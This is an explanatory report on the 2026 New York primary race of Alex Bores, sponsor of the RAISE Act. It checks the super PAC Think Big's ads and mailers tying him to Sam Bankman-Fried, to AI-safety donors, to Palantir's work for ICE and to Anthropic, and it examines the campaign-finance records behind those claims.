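The first line uses the wrong tense. It would have been accurate if the narrator had said "was backed in 2022", because groups that Bankman-Fried funded did back Bores that year, when he was running for the State Assembly. The Washington Times (2022) reported that FTX went bankrupt that November, which wiped out the fortune behind the groups. By December 2025 Bankman-Fried was in prison and had no political operation. A reader who commented on the Slashdot story asked how he could still be funding anything, which shows how easily the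 ad's wording could mislead.

More generously, the "groups" could mean today's AI safety organisations. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture and lists Bankman-Fried among the donors behind more than $1 billion of work on catastrophic risk from AI. But Roytburg reported that she named Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest funder. An ad about who funds AI safety would have had to name Moskovitz first, and very few people would have found his name alarming.

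The newspaper story did not support the line either. It was evidently about the October 2025 dinner where Bores helped raise nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. That money went to the governor, so it does not show who was backing Bores, and Bankman-Fried had no part in it. But viewers who saw a newspaper on the screen would have assumed that a journalist had confirmed the narrator's claim.

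The dinner deserves scrutiny, but for reasons the ad left out. According to LittleSis (2026), a watchdog group that tracks wealthy donors, the co-host was Jack O'Donnell, a Buffalo lobbyist. His firm's client was Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, and the firm boasted in OD&A's *Monday Morning Memo* that its team had "led the advocacy efforts" for the RAISE Act. The bill did not reach the governor until December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). So while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill, its sponsor and a lobbyist working for it held a fundraising dinner for her.

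LittleSis went through Hochul's filings for July 2025 to January 2026 and found at least $202,000 from 17 donors with ties to AI. Several worked at Anthropic or had worked at OpenAI, and others worked at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy). Many had links to effective altruism, though in some cases LittleSis's evidence was that the donor had posted on the movement's online forum. Neyman gave $7,000. The list covers six months of donations, not just one evening, and includes $5,000 from Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who had helped start Leading the Future.

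If the donors hoped to buy an intact bill, Hochul's amendments disappointed them.

The question about children was the ad's main emotional appeal. The word "that" in it could refer to Bankman-Fried, who was in prison and was not shaping anything, to the unnamed groups, or to Bores. The ad linked parents' real worry to a man they had good reason to despise, and left them to connect both to a law that has no provisions about children.

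### The March 2026 mailer

Think Big brought up Bankman-Fried again in March 2026, in a mailer to voters in the district. Think Big told them that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from the former head of FTX, that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", and that they should "do better than Bores". *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, a CoinDesk story reposted by MEXC, quotes the mailer and describes it as presenting Bores as out of step with his constituents, which fits Vlasto's plan to make him an outlier.

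The mailer was more specific than the ad about the past support because it gave an amount. CoinDesk confirmed the figure using state election filings.

The mailer's claim about "buddies" is in the present tense and concerns the race for Congress, but CoinDesk's account of the mailer does not name any of them. Asked about the claim, a Think Big spokesperson pointed to 2022, saying that Bores had "raked in over $100,000" from Bankman-Fried's "sordid political network" and "refuses to acknowledge the connection". Bores's campaign did not respond to CoinDesk's request for comment.

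The buddies were presumably effective altruists, since Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's biggest benefactors and people from the movement were giving to Bores. But the movement has thousands of members, and belonging to it does not make a donor Bankman-Fried's friend. Unless Think Big had evidence of personal ties that it did not publish, the claim is unsupported.

The same test would also tie the network's own donors to Bankman-Fried. In 2022 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave money to GMI PAC, a crypto committee involving the FTX executive Ryan Salame, according to The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022). GMI PAC passed $500,000 to another committee, Web3 Forward. Bankman-Fried had given $2 million to the committee behind Web3 Forward, according to Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022), and The Block's figures suggest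 that this was GMI PAC. In one Illinois primary, Web3 Forward spent $491,000 and Bankman-Fried's own super PAC spent $500,000 on the same candidate.

Two of the largest donors to Leading the Future had put money into the same political fund as Bankman-Fried, and an FTX executive had been involved in it. That is a closer financial connection to him than any the published account of the mailer gives for the people funding Bores in 2026, though it doesn't make the two donors his friends. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, made the general point that the donor circles overlapped on the day CoinDesk's story appeared. She also noted that the network's leaders had said they would run whatever campaign proved most effective.

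### The $100,000 from 2022

Protect Our Future, the super PAC that helped Bores in 2022, raised $28 million, of which Bankman-Fried supplied $27 million, according to The Washington Times. On 29 June 2022, The Block reported that Bores, whom the group had endorsed, had won the Democratic primary for his Assembly seat the day before. The only other candidate for state office in New York the group helped was Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado, according to CoinDesk. Its support for Bores was worth more than $100,000, a large sum for a state legislative race.

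Bores did not control Protect Our Future's spending. City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022) noted that the group, as a super PAC, could not coordinate with candidates. The phrase "raked in" therefore wrongly suggests that Bores received the money.

Bores also had some direct help. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe co-hosted a fundraiser for his Assembly campaign, according to The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022). Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit with an ordinary political action committee, which shared funders and staff with the super PAC. A candidate has to agree to a fundraiser, so Bores knew the family was helping him. A candidate also keeps what a fundraiser brings in, so if any of the $100,000 came from that event, Bores controlled that part.

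The Bankman-Frieds' spokesman told The Intercept that they were supporting "champions for pandemic prevention". Critics suspected that they were buying goodwill for crypto, and some of the candidates they chose were enthusiasts for the industry. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the super PAC as a major vehicle for effective altruism's involvement in politics, with an emphasis on pandemics and the long-term future. The campaign against Bores was partly right on this point, since an effective altruist political operation did support him at the start of his career. But the operation's publicly stated cause was pandemics, and its spokesman did not mention AI among its reasons.

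The dates are the main problem for Think Big. Bores won his primary in June 2022. FTX collapsed that November, days after the general election that put him in the Assembly. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, so he was not a felon when Bores had the support. By Bores's account, he sent his first draft of the RAISE Act to AI developers in August 2024, when Bankman-Fried had no money left to give.

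In the summer of 2022, few people in Democratic politics would have thought a connection to Bankman-Fried shameful. He had become the Democratic National Committee's biggest single donor that May. CoinDesk later counted 196 members of Congress, more than a third of the total, who had received campaign support from him or other FTX executives. The Intercept's August 2022 article sharply criticized FTX's political spending and named Bores. A month later, the publication accepted $500,000 from Bankman-Fried's foundation, which its editors have since disclosed in a note on the article.

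### Who gave to Bores's campaign for Congress

The donations of late 2025 are better evidence for the network than anything about Bankman-Fried. Donors tied to AI safety groups gave Bores about $420,000 and employees of AI labs gave about $364,000, though the two groups may overlap. Only a small share of his money came from the district. In February 2026, three quarters of his donations came from outside New York State, largely from wealthy advocates of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

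Later filings show the same pattern. Employees of Anthropic had given him $186,000 by the end of March 2026, more than they gave to any other candidate, as Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found in federal records. The article suggests that effective altruism may be part of the reason why staff at AI companies give so much. Bores also received donations from employees of Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the movement. Staff at Coefficient Giving made 33 contributions to him, worth $95,190, according to Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving*. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main donor, as Transformer discloses, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these figures.)

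Federal law limits an individual to $3,500 for a primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so $420,000 requires at least 60 people. No single donor to Bores's own campaign could have had the kind of hold over him that "bankrolling" suggests one or two patrons had. But 60 people who share one strong concern can matter to a campaign as much as one rich donor, and a Manhattan voter could reasonably ask why so much of a local candidate's money came from California.

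Some of the money came in response to an appeal from Neyman. He published it on LessWrong, a website popular with people who worry about AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 October 2025, the day Bores entered the race. He urged readers to give $7,000 each, and to do it that day because campaigns like to announce how much they raised in their first 24 hours.

Neyman guessed that Bores had a 20% chance of winning and that another $85,000 on launch day would raise it by one percentage point. At that rate, each additional expected win would cost about $8.5 million in donations. He then estimated that putting Bores in Congress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, and concluded that few other uses of the money would be nearly as effective. He said that the 1 in 5,000 figure depended on his own views about AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could check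 it.

A document that measures the value of a House seat in terms of human survival would have given an opponent strong evidence that Bores had doomer supporters. Think Big did not use it in the ads and mailers that reporters quoted, which tied Bores to Bankman-Fried instead.

Neyman later added a notice that he spoke for himself, not for the effective altruism (EA) community, but others in the movement were just as keen on Bores. One commenter on his post wrote that Bores had "great EA-minded staff around him" and cared about the movement's other priorities, such as animal welfare. As the primary approached, supporters urged one another to canvass and to message everyone they knew in the district.

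### From his donors to his motives

Vlasto's accusation was about more than who gave. He said that Bores had pushed the legislation "to appease" these supporters, which is a claim about why he acted. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

- People who fear a catastrophe from AI gave Bores much of his money.
- Bores knew who they were and what they wanted.
- He wrote the RAISE Act to win or keep their support.
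- The act therefore serves an ideology, and voters should distrust it.

The filings establish the claim about money. There is also good evidence that Bores knew his donors' views. Neyman's post gave readers a special donation link, and a commenter pointed out that the campaign could use it to see where the money came from. Bores also co-hosted the Hochul dinner with the lobbyist for an AI safety group.

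The main question, then, is whether Bores wrote the RAISE Act for these donors. The record suggests that he didn't, and that the bill attracted their money. He first drafted it more than a year before any of the donations to his congressional campaign. The donors also explained their reasons at the time. Neyman told readers to give because Bores had sponsored the bill and had spent "a huge amount of political capital" on it.

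The network could have answered that the events of 2022 mattered a good deal because they began a relationship, though it did not make this argument in any reported statement. Bores had known effective altruist donors since that year and had seen what they could do in a primary. An ambitious legislator might have written a bill in 2024 to attract similar donors for his next campaign, and the bill's subject was much closer to their concerns than to those of most New Yorkers. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and that few people share the billionaires' fear of extinction.

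No document or witness supports this theory, and Bores's conduct fits it badly. He gave up independent audits when industry objected, accepted the companies' corrections, and defended the weaker version that Hochul wanted. If his main purpose had been to appease people who fear extinction, he would have had reason to fight harder on each point, though he may have judged that a weaker law was better than none. The theory is still coherent, and nobody can rule it out, since politicians do think ahead.

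The weakest step in the argument is the inference from Bores's motives to the merits of his bill. Even if he had written every line with donors in mind, a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents within 72 hours would be just as good or bad. Adelstein made a similar reply to Sacks, saying that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". A politician's donors do give voters a reason to look harder at his bills, but voters still have to judge what the bills say, and the network's criticisms of the text were mostly poor.

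The argument is also far too broad, because nearly every politician takes money from donors who agree with him. Leading the Future exists to get such donors' money to politicians who favour light regulation, and its own backers had investments that the RAISE Act might affect. If money from people with a stake in a policy were enough to discredit it, the network's "one smart national policy" would be discredited as well.

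### Bores's own account and the word "doomer"

Bores gave a simpler explanation for the bill, that Congress was doing nothing and a state could act. Neyman says Bores made AI safety his first priority after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, in September 2024. If Bores did circulate a draft that August, as he says, he was already working on the bill, and the veto can only have made it seem more urgent. Neither man mentions donors as a reason, but neither would do so even if donors had been one.

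The fullest account of what Bores believes about the danger is his interview with The New York Editorial Board on 7 May 2026. The journalist Ben Smith asked for his "p-doom", a half-joking term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Bores declined to give a number, then came close to giving one. The risk was high enough to be "a real concern of the federal government", he said, and he agreed that it was large enough to count in whole percentage points. He said that the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 10% and that he thought this reasonable. (Surveys of researchers have produced medians of 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question.)

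Smith then asked about the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which argues that building a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Bores had read it "with interest" but said it was not his point of view. He expressed his disagreement mildly, mentioning differences over "the exact calculations".

When another interviewer suggested that he was trying to instil fear, Bores objected that he used AI all the time and paid for two chatbots. His mother has multiple sclerosis, and he said he was excited about what AI might do for autoimmune diseases. He said a tenth of Americans wanted to reverse AI's development, another tenth, represented by Leading the Future, wanted to "let it rip", and the remaining 80%, including him, saw both benefits and harms and wanted a say. This was his answer to the outlier strategy, because it put him in the majority and his attackers on the fringe. He did not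 name a poll for these figures.

Bores did not disown his supporters. Asked about an endorsement from Our Revolution, a left-wing group linked to Bernie Sanders, he said that he told every group what he agreed and disagreed with, and that members of his coalition did not agree on everything. The same answer would apply to the effective altruists who supported him.

Whether Bores is a "doomer" depends on the definition. If the word means anyone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe or human extinction, he is one by his own account. Transformer reported that his campaign platform called for preparations for AI going badly wrong, including a kill switch. But that definition also covers a large share of AI researchers, which makes the label much less damaging. Vlasto's phrase about "ideologically motivated" supporters works as a criticism only if a doomer is someone whose fear has overcome his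 judgement and who would stop AI altogether if he could. Bores said he did not want to stop AI, and the law he wrote lets companies continue building it.

People can support the RAISE Act without believing that AI could cause human extinction, because the act also covers far smaller disasters.

Some people who were much more worried about AI than Bores had noticed that his views differed from theirs. In a comment on Neyman's appeal, one reader pointed to a thread in which Bores had praised California's SB 53 as a way to win the AI race and called safety "the pro-innovation position". The reader found the thread "troubling", wanted a politician who might support a pause in AI development, and was not sure that Bores would.

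## Why did the campaign turn from AI to Palantir and immigration enforcement?

Six weeks after its December ad about the RAISE Act, Think Big began running a second ad. It was about Bores's former employer, Palantir, and the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In the lines that reporters quoted, the narrator did not mention AI or the bill. Think Big raised Palantir again in February and May.

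### The January ad

Think Big paid $326,002 for cable, digital and print advertising on 23 January 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC. The December ad had cost about a third as much. City & State reported that the new ad's narrator accused Bores of "building and selling the tech for ICE" and of "powering their deportations", and said he had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from it.

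Wright's CNN story, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, quoted more of the script. "He's running from his past, while ICE is in our communities," the narrator said, as Bores's LinkedIn page flashed on the screen. The ad ended, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." A New York Times column described anxious electronic music and pictures of paramilitaries in the street.

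ICE was already in the news. Federal agents had killed Renee Good in Minneapolis earlier that month, and they killed a second person there the weekend the ad came out. Micah Lasher travelled to the city that weekend to join the protests. Most of the Democrats in the race, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE, and Bores had also called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary. The ad was most likely to upset voters who agreed with him about ICE.

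Others had already made this criticism. Earlier that month, City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) had described his history at the company in detail. Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had also objected to sending people to Washington whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery" behind ICE. Its president, Kirsten John Foy, did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC.

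### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014. When he left in March 2019, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. ICE was already a customer when he arrived and still was when he left, so the overlap the ad implied is real.

Palantir's software was also available to the division of ICE that carries out deportations. Early in Trump's first term, the company said it worked only with Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE division that investigates crimes such as trafficking. But The Intercept reported in 2017 that both divisions had access to the case management system Palantir had built. The phrase "powering their deportations" is loaded, but it has some basis as a description of Palantir during Bores's last two years there.

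The claim has much less support as a description of Bores himself. He told City & State that he never worked on the ICE contract, and that his contracts were with agencies including the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. According to his campaign, the government once asked him to include immigration work in the Justice Department contract and he declined. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, which would be the obvious candidate for "Bores' tech". His campaign told City & State that Palantir had used the software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department, and never for ICE.

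All of this comes from Bores and his staff, who had good reason to play down a connection to ICE. Some outside support came from two current and three former Palantir employees who spoke to Fast Company, according to Briefly's summary of the story, *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that they thought the ad highly deceptive. They knew the company firsthand, but they also had their own reason to dislike the ad, which made Palantir look sinister.

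The best argument for the ad is that Bores helped lead Palantir's federal business and so shares some responsibility for it, even if colleagues handled the ICE contract. Software companies also reuse code, so code that his team wrote for the Justice Department could in principle have ended up in a product that ICE used. His statement that he never worked on the ICE contract would not rule that out. But Think Big would have needed evidence that this happened, and the published accounts of the ad include none.

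Bores could plausibly have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars in total over his more than four years at Palantir. But the narrator said he was paid that money for building and selling technology for ICE, which would be true only if he had done that work.

The ad's two central claims, that Bores built and sold technology for ICE and that his technology powers the agency, are therefore unsupported. Think Big could have made an accurate ad that was nearly as damaging by telling voters that he worked for years at a company that equipped ICE, rose to a senior position in its government business, and stayed for about two years after critics began to object publicly.

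### The cease-and-desist letter

Over the weekend of 24 and 25 January, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. The campaign alleged that the ad contained "false and defamatory statements" that he had worked for, enabled or profited from supporting ICE, and argued that they had harmed his personal and professional standing and his chances in the election. It also accused Think Big of placing its order so late on Friday that stations could not withdraw the ad over the weekend.

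The campaign also sent letters to the television stations, and these had a better chance of working. US law forbids broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ad, and in return protects them from liability for any defamation in it. Neither rule applies to a super PAC's ad. A station may refuse to air it, and if the station airs one that is defamatory, the person attacked may be able to sue both the station and the sponsor. So campaigns often write to stations about outside groups' ads, hoping that a cautious lawyer will have them taken off the air.

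Josh Vlasto, Think Big's treasurer, accused Bores of posturing and said his record showed "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He then demanded that Bores disclose the full scope of his work at Palantir, including his pay, his customers, the products he worked on, and whether the company had used those products in its dealings with ICE.

That last demand was an odd defence of the ad, because Think Big had already told voters as fact that Bores's technology powered ICE. If Vlasto had evidence for this, he did not need to ask, and he offered none in the statement that City & State quoted. It was still a fair question to ask a candidate, and Bores could have answered it more fully than he did. One of the other details Vlasto wanted, the length of Bores's employment, was already public.

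The stations' decisions are less clear. When City & State reported on the dispute that Monday, it was unclear whether any of them planned to remove the ad. Think Big had no lasting trouble buying airtime. The Campaign Legal Center lists cable advertising payments of $231,969 on 4 February and $98,751 on 20 February, although some of that money may have bought other ads.

Letters like this are fairly common in American campaigns, but candidates do not send one for every negative ad. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist, told City & State that campaigns use them when they think an opponent has gone beyond the usual gamesmanship into "outright lying". She was speaking generally and did not give a view on the Bores ad.

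### Was the network hypocritical?

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and supports Trump, was one of the first backers of Leading the Future. Bores therefore accused the network of hypocrisy. "I quit their company over its ICE contract," he said in a statement to Wright, adding that his attackers had profited from the contract and were now using the money to lie about him.

Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given his money to American Mission, the network's affiliate for Republican races, and not to Think Big. The filings support his account. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to be Lonsdale's company, according to the Campaign Legal Center. By late April 2026, Think Big had reported $10 million from Leading the Future, the parent group, and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. The Campaign Legal Center does not list Lonsdale among Leading the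 Future's donors either.

But the separation between the affiliates is thin. Leading the Future funds both, their mission statements are almost identical except for the party's name, and Vlasto helps run the parent and is treasurer of the affiliate that attacked Bores. A donor who pays for the network's Republican work leaves more of the parent's money for its Democratic work. City & State called Vlasto's point a "technical distinction", which seems right.

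Bores and his supporters also overstated their case. His phrase "their company" suggested that the ad's funders owned Palantir, but most of the network's money came from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans. Lonsdale's $250,000 was a tiny part of the more than $125 million that the Campaign Legal Center counted. Some supporters falsely described Think Big as a PAC sponsored by Palantir. CNN corrected Wright's story to clarify that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors.

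The network took money from Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, and then used Palantir's reputation to attack Bores, a former employee. There is reason to doubt that the network objected to Palantir's work for ICE, since it showed no concern about it except when attacking him. Neither point affects whether the ad was true. Its claims about Bores's work would have been just as unsupported coming from a sponsor with no connection to Lonsdale.

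### The February spot about donations

In February, Think Big ran an ad about the money that Palantir employees had given to Bores. The super PAC spent about $920,000 against him that month, but it is hard to tell how much of this went to the ad, because committees report only a general purpose for each payment. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 14 February, lists $113,611 for digital advertising and production, $11,111 for more digital advertising, and $72,895 for a mailing, but does not describe their content.

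Bores had been open about the donations. In October 2025, after he celebrated raising $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate, a user on X asked how much had come from people connected to Palantir. He replied that current employees had given $15,200, just over 1% of the total. The figure left out former employees, who he said were harder to search for. City & State found that Palantir staff had also given to his Assembly campaigns.

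These donations came from individuals, many of whom may have been former colleagues, and do not show that Palantir supported Bores. The total was also too small to have much influence on a campaign of that size. But the donations were awkward for a candidate who said he had left Palantir on principle.

Palantir money was becoming a problem for other Democrats at the same time, and Think Big was using an attack that they were already using on each other. Wright reported in February that Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow, both of Colorado, would give tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups to offset donations from Palantir employees. In a debate for the Illinois Senate primary, Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton attacked Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi for taking money from Palantir's chief technology officer. Another super PAC had run social media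 ads against Brad Lander, a candidate in a neighbouring New York district, over the city's investment in the company.

### The May ad and his reason for leaving

Think Big slowed its spending at the end of April, then returned to the air in the second week of May with an ad questioning Bores's stated reason for leaving Palantir. By 19 May, it had booked $350,000 of advertising for the month, according to *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), a Politico report citing the ad tracker AdImpact. Vlasto said that Bores and his supporters were "defensive and nervous" about anything that undermined his image as a victim.

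This attack was more pointed than the one in January. Bores answered every question about Palantir by saying he had resigned over its work for ICE. If voters stopped believing that, they would think worse of his years at the company and of his honesty.

He had given this explanation long before the network existed. In 2022 he said he had objected to the ICE work internally and quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract without the safeguards he wanted. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, later told City & State that he made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let ICE use its software for deportations instead of limiting it to drug and human trafficking cases, as under President Obama. She said he gave up an offer of stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

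The dates fit this account only loosely. Palantir renewed the ICE contract in August 2019, five months after Bores left. Cass said Bores had expected the renewal, and the company may well have decided on it before signing. Even so, his 2022 statement makes the sequence sound tidier than it was. He also lined up his next job, at the anti-money-laundering company Merlon.ai, before he resigned, as most people do whatever their reason for leaving.

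His delay is harder to explain. People inside and outside Palantir had been calling on it to stop working with ICE well before he left, and The Intercept's report on the deportation division's access came out in 2017. The only internal objections Bores described to City & State were conversations with colleagues. He may have hoped to persuade Palantir to end the work, or needed time to decide, but a voter could reasonably think he was slower to act than his campaign suggested.

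On the other hand, refusing a non-disclosure agreement and giving up stock options would be strange for someone leaving only for a better job. Bores told CNN that his decision cost him "millions of dollars", a figure that depends on what the options would later have been worth. Palantir's market value has risen more than tenfold since 2022, so the figure could be right. The ad's question was legitimate, but the public record fits his explanation better than it fits the suggestion that he made it up.

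### The known ads and mailings

The table lists the ads and mailings against Bores whose subject or cost is on record. In June, the Associated Press story *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) covered an ad that portrayed Bores as bought and sold. Think Big also reported spending $81,618 on a mailing against him that month.

| Date | Form | Subject | AI mentioned? | Reported cost |
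|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ad | The RAISE Act and Sam Bankman-Fried | Yes | $118,350 |
| January 2026 | TV, digital and print ad | Palantir's work for ICE | Not in the quoted lines | $326,002 |
| Late January to mid-February 2026 | Four payments for mailings | Not reported | Not reported | $317,788 in total |
| February 2026 | Spot | Donations from Palantir employees | Not reported | Not reported separately |
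| March 2026 | Mailer | Bankman-Fried's past support and his "buddies" | Not in the quoted lines | Not reported separately |
| May 2026 | Ad | Why Bores left Palantir | Not reported | $350,000 booked for the month by 19 May |
| June 2026 | Ad | Bores as bought and sold | Not reported | Not reported separately |
| June 2026 | Mailing | Not reported | Not reported | $81,618 |

The list is far from complete. It leaves out many digital ads that no reporter described, as well as text messages, which cost $60,000 in one January payment and $50,000 in one March payment. Think Big had spent a little over $2.4 million against Bores when the Campaign Legal Center prepared its complaint at the end of April. By 10 June, it had reported spending $6.47 million for 2026 alone. Think Big therefore spent well over half of the money in the last few weeks before the primary, and the ads that reporters quoted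 earlier in the year are a small part of what voters saw. The evidence that the campaign turned away from AI is strong for the winter but weaker for the final weeks.

### Why the subject changed

Leading the Future's leaders had said they would run whatever campaign proved most effective, and in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, an ad about ICE was likely to move more votes than one about AI rules. City & State expected the race to depend largely on how the candidates would fight Trump's agenda.

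Think Big's spending fits this explanation. The Campaign Legal Center lists payments on 5 and 8 January for research, about two weeks before the ICE ad, and roughly $600,000 for polling between late January and the end of March. Some of this was probably for the two Illinois primaries in which Think Big was also active. Still, a group that spends this much on polling is unlikely to choose the subjects of its ads by conviction alone.

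Bores predicted that the network would avoid AI because the public favours rules for it. A 2025 Gallup survey that Wright cited supported his view of public opinion. In it, 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Common Dreams argued that Leading the Future seemed to understand that the industry's reputation was becoming toxic to voters. If so, an ad telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores had regulated AI companies might have won him support.

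But unpopularity cannot be the whole reason, because the other side mostly avoided AI as well. According to Particle News, ads from both Leading the Future and its rival Public First largely left it out in the early 2026 primaries and concentrated on subjects such as immigration, Trump and health care. Voters who want AI rules can still care much more about deportations. Public First had the more popular position on AI but still focused on other subjects, which suggests that both networks thought few people would decide their vote on AI.

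Neither explanation accounts for Think Big's December ad, which attacked the RAISE Act. If AI was a poor subject for voters, a super PAC with experienced strategists should have known that before paying for the ad. Think Big may have tried the argument, seen that it did not work and moved on.

Adam Billen of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, read the first two ads as a single message to lawmakers. On this reading, the December ad showed politicians what Bores had done to offend the industry, and the January ad showed them what could happen next. The second ad did not need to mention AI, because politicians and reporters already knew why Think Big was attacking him. An unrelated subject would even make the warning more effective. A legislator might feel able to defend an AI bill in public, but almost everyone in politics has an old job, a donor or a vote that would look bad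 in a 30-second ad.

The network's statements to the press give this reading some support. When Vlasto defended the ICE ad in January, he moved directly from Palantir to Bores's AI legislation. In Wright's story about the same ad, Jesse Hunt, a strategist working with Leading the Future, talked about fractured regulation and the danger of stunting innovation. Although the ad shown to voters was about ICE, both men focused on AI when they spoke to reporters, whose stories other politicians would read.

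This does not prove that the network planned the two ads as a pair. Strategists who cared only about beating Bores might also have opened with a small ad on their real grievance and then switched to a stronger attack. Both explanations could also be true, since the network could have chosen the ICE ad both as its best available argument to Manhattan Democrats and as a warning to legislators elsewhere. Billen's reading adds a reason for the network to announce its motive so openly at the start and then leave it out of its next ad.

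## Was Bores another AI company's candidate, as the ads and his rivals said?

In the last weeks of the race, Leading the Future changed its account of who backed Bores. In January, Josh Vlasto told reporters that Bores was appeasing "doomer" supporters. In May, he attributed any support for Bores to "direct financial investments" by Anthropic, its investors and the "dark money groups it funds", according to *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler*. Dark money is political spending by groups that do not have to name their donors. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, was one of the network's largest donors.

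Vlasto said these backers had funded Bores's campaign launch, and that anyone who endorsed him in order to take on billionaires was foolish or had not looked him up online. Alyssa Cass, Bores's spokesperson, replied that Vlasto was accusing teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates of falling for a trick.

Think Big soon put the charge on television, in an ad shown to viewers of a 4 June debate that called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Later that month, Vlasto told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday published, that his group had said "from day one" that Anthropic and its allies would spend millions on Bores. The passages reporters quoted from the network's first statements about Bores discuss patchwork laws and ideology and do not mention Anthropic. On primary day, a Leading the Future spokesperson claimed that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending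 war and had put $21 million into the race through five "dark-money super PACs", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY*.

### Fanatics or competitors

The "doomer" charge was that Bores served people with a sincere but extreme fear of AI, while the Anthropic charge was that he served a company that wanted rules that suited its business. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already made a similar accusation, that Anthropic was trying to bring in AI regulation "through Blue states like California".

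Both charges can be true of the same group of supporters. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which preachers supported on principle and illegal sellers for profit. Both charges can even be true of one person, since an Anthropic researcher may fear what AI could do and also own shares in the company.

The two accusations are harder to reconcile when applied to Bores himself. Serving people who fear extinction from AI would mean trying to slow down every frontier developer, including Anthropic, while serving Anthropic would mean leaving it free to grow. Vlasto also undercut his January statement in May, when he attributed any support for Bores to Anthropic's investments. That would mean nobody supported Bores out of ideology. A milder claim, that some of Bores's backers feared AI and some had a stake in an AI company, would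 have been close to the truth.

### What Anthropic gave, and what its employees gave

Anthropic announced its $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit would educate the public and work with politicians of both parties who shared its priorities, such as transparency about frontier models. The announcement did not mention any limit on using the money in elections, and many reporters assumed there was none. Bloomberg Law, for example, headlined its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

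But two months later, a spokesperson said Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the donation to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the company's earlier silence had probably helped Public First, because donors and politicians believed a very rich company was paying for its campaigns. In July, after the primary, Anthropic gave the nonprofit another $20 million and said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

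By Anthropic's account, none of its money paid for an ad supporting Bores. Outsiders cannot check this, because Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors or say which donor's money paid for what. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who helps run it, told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a site that tracks technology money in politics, describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, but that overstates the company's share if Public First's own figures are right.

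The restriction still made less difference than it might seem to. If Anthropic paid for public education, Public First Action could save its other donors' money for elections. Tax rules also bar a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must stay under half of total spending. Every dollar of Anthropic's that the group spent on education therefore raised the amount it could legally spend on candidates, including Bores.

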